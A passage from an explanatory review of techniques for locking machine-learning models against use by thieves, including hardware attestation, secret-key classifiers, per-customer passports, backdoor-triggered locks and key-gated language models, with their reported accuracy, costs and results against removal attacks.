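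The tests covered six Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. Every marked model passed, and no layer of an unmarked model passed. The marks barely affected answer quality, and the checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token. When Zhang and colleagues retrained four of the 32 layers in a Llama 3 model, exactly those four failed, and when they retrained all 32, all failed.

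They argue that forging the marks or misleading the protected program would be too difficult, but they support this mainly by reasoning from the design. They also assume that the phone's operating system and trusted execution environment are secure. Recent attacks on trusted execution environments make the assumption about the latter less safe than it was in 2019.

DeepAttest and AttestLLM protect a device from models that the device's maker hasn't approved, such as one installed by a dishonest reseller. They don't solve the developer's problem, because an ordinary computer doesn't look for a mark and will run a copy of an approved model normally.

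### Image classifiers that need a secret key

The developer can also train the model itself to give good answers only when the input contains a secret. Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AUTHNET*, did this for image classifiers. An authorised user multiplies each image by a secret mask and adds a secret offset:

image′ = mask × image + offset.

The key strongly activates some middle-layer neurons that normally do very little. The developer then retrains the later layers on images with the key and correct labels, and on images without the key and with random labels. These layers learn to classify an image properly only when those neurons are active.

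On six small networks, using the key reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Without the key, accuracy averaged about 22% and ranged from 14% to 35%. Protection was weakest for AlexNet, which classified 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without the key, more than three times the rate from guessing. The extra step added 0.5% to 4.5% to the running time.

Cai and colleagues tried several ways to defeat the lock:

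- Retraining on other image collections raised keyless accuracy to 49% at most, and also damaged accuracy with the key.
- Removing weights never raised keyless accuracy above 50%.
- Training an imitation on the locked model's answers gave 26% accuracy, compared with 83% to 86% for an imitation of the unlocked model.
- Searching for a substitute key with 5% of the training data restored 71% accuracy on ResNet-18, compared with 91% for the real key.

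The paper treats the remaining gap of 20 points as protection. This seems generous, because the search raised the stolen model's accuracy from 22% to 71% using a small part of the original data. The first test also gives little evidence of how the protection would hold up against a thief who retrains the model on the task it was built for.

### A separate passport for each customer

If every customer has the same key, one leaked key unlocks every copy. Xu and colleagues give each customer a slightly different model and a matching secret called a passport.

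Many networks contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the incoming numbers. An ordinary model stores γ and β, but in CHIP some layers calculate them from the passport. Suppose x is 14, μ is 10 and σ is 2. If the right passport gives γ = 1.5 and β = 1, the output is 4. Another passport might give γ = −0.5 and β = 3, which makes the output 2. Errors like this spread through the later layers.

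The tests used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on four image collections, and a network that classifies graphs. With the right passport, accuracy was about the same as for unprotected models. With another customer's passport, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to below 21%. Answering took about 1.3 times as long, and training the master model took 3.4 to 3.7 times as long. Making copies for five customers then took only 6 to 10 minutes.

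Xu and colleagues also retrained the models, moved them to new tasks and removed weights. The ownership mark usually survived, which helps in a dispute, but these tests didn't measure whether a retrained model still needed its passport. In another test, an attacker with a genuine passport and 30% of the training data made a different working passport, with an average accuracy loss of about 14 points.

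A passport is also easy to copy. If a hospital employee gives the model and its passport to someone else, that person can use both on any suitable computer. The developer could at least identify the hospital by testing which customer's passport makes the leaked copy work.

### A hardware fingerprint as the trigger

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the secret from the device. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern. Attackers normally use one to make a model misbehave, but Yang and colleagues use one to make the model behave well only when the pattern is present. They trained classifiers with correct labels for images containing a 3-by-3-pixel pattern and random wrong labels for images without it.

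The authorised device would generate the pattern from its hardware fingerprint, but no real device did this in the experiments. A fixed pattern also has the weakness of a password, since anyone who records it can add it to images on another machine.

Yang and colleagues tested four networks on four image collections. ResNet-18 scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10 with the pattern and 6.0% without it, which is worse than guessing because the training rewarded wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the lock reduced accuracy in authorised use from 76.4% to 69.9%.

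An attacker can try to regain accuracy by searching for a working pattern. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, two existing methods for finding backdoors restored accuracy to 31% and 35%. A search designed to attack this lock restored it to 94.3%, so the basic lock gave no protection against that search. The same search was much less successful on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 categories, where it reached 14% accuracy out of a possible 53%.

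To resist this search, Yang and colleagues added random noise during training. The hardened model runs on many noisy copies of each image and takes a majority vote, which should make it slower, though they report no timings.

| ResNet-18 with the hardened lock | Original model | With the pattern | Without it | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 62.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
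| Tiny ImageNet | 56.3% | 18.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |

The search no longer helped, but the model also became much less accurate for authorised users. On Tiny ImageNet, it gave them the right answer less than a fifth of the time, hardly more often than it did for someone without the pattern.

Yang and colleagues call the hardened lock "certifiable" because the noise provides a mathematical guarantee. The model's answer to an image can't change if the total change to the image is smaller than

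R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower limit on how often the model gives its top answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, R is about 0.76. The guarantee can't cover every pattern, because the genuine one has to change the answer. It also covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't apply to a thief who retrains the model.

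The retraining test was very small, with 100 images and ten passes. The lock survived, but a thief might well have thousands of images.

### Locks for language models

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* suggests future research on locks that stop a stolen model from working. Cai and colleagues discuss how their method might work on text but don't test it.

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, tested a lock on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. If a request lacks a valid key, the software running the model multiplies the model's internal numbers by a scrambling matrix just before the model chooses each token. Khan also trained the models to give a fixed refusal when a request has no key.

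Without a key, both models scored zero on a set of about 20 school mathematics problems. With a key, Llama solved 67%, down from 94% before the change, while Qwen rose from 35% to 40%. These samples are too small for precise comparisons. The lock also reduced tokens per second by about 40%. Khan didn't test attempts to remove it.

The scrambling depends on the software around the model, and Khan assumes that nobody can bypass that software. This assumption may be reasonable on the developer's own server, but a thief who copies the model's files can run them with different software.

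In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) lock individual abilities, such as mathematics or coding, so that a chatbot company can charge extra for them. They report that the model refused every request for a locked ability, that attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that the unlocked abilities lost less than 7% of their performance. The company keeps the weights, so these results apply to customers who haven't paid, not to someone with a copy of the file.

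*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a simpler way to make a file incomplete. The developer removes a small set of the most important weights and gives them only to authorised users. An adapter can't serve as the missing part, because the underlying model still works without it. The paper leaves for future work both large language models and attackers who know how the developer chose the weights.

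### Secret keys and trained-in locks

The table compares the main results. All the percentages in the third and fourth columns are accuracy.

| Method | Models tested | Authorised | Unauthorised | Running cost | Result of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues, scrambled weights | One image classifier | 95.4% | 10% | Only when loading | Days to try every 20-bit fingerprint; infeasible at 256 bits |
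| Zhang and colleagues | Language models, 1 to 15 billion parameters | Almost unchanged | The device stops the model | 8–9% more time | Checks detected replaced layers |
| Cai and colleagues | Six image classifiers | 75–98% | 14–35% | 0.5–4.5% more time | A substitute key restored 71% on ResNet-18 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two image classifiers and a graph network | About 95% (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Under 21% | About 30% more time | The ownership mark survived; the lock's survival wasn't tested |
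| Yang and colleagues, basic lock | Four image classifiers | 94.1% (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | 6.0% | Not reported | A search restored 94.3% |
| Khan | Two language models, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | 40% and 67% on mathematics | 0% | About 40% fewer tokens per second | None tested |

Encrypting the hospital's model with a random 256-bit key would protect the stored file even from a thief who knew how the encryption worked. AES has withstood decades of public attempts to break it, and it works the same way on a language model's weights as on an image classifier's. The result for ResNet-18 should therefore carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model, provided that the fingerprint is as hard to guess as a random 256-bit key.

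A trained-in lock doesn't have this kind of support. The stolen weights still contain the model's abilities, and the developer is relying on nobody finding an easy way to restore them. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. On the same ResNet-18 model, Yang and colleagues restored 31% accuracy with an older search and 94% with their own, so anyone who had tried only the older search would have thought the lock was fairly strong.

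One possible advantage of trained-in locks is that they can still apply after decryption. If a model were protected only by encryption, the hospital's administrator could copy it from the server's memory while it was running, and the copy would work anywhere. A copy of a model with a trained-in lock would still need its secret input, although the administrator might find that in memory too.
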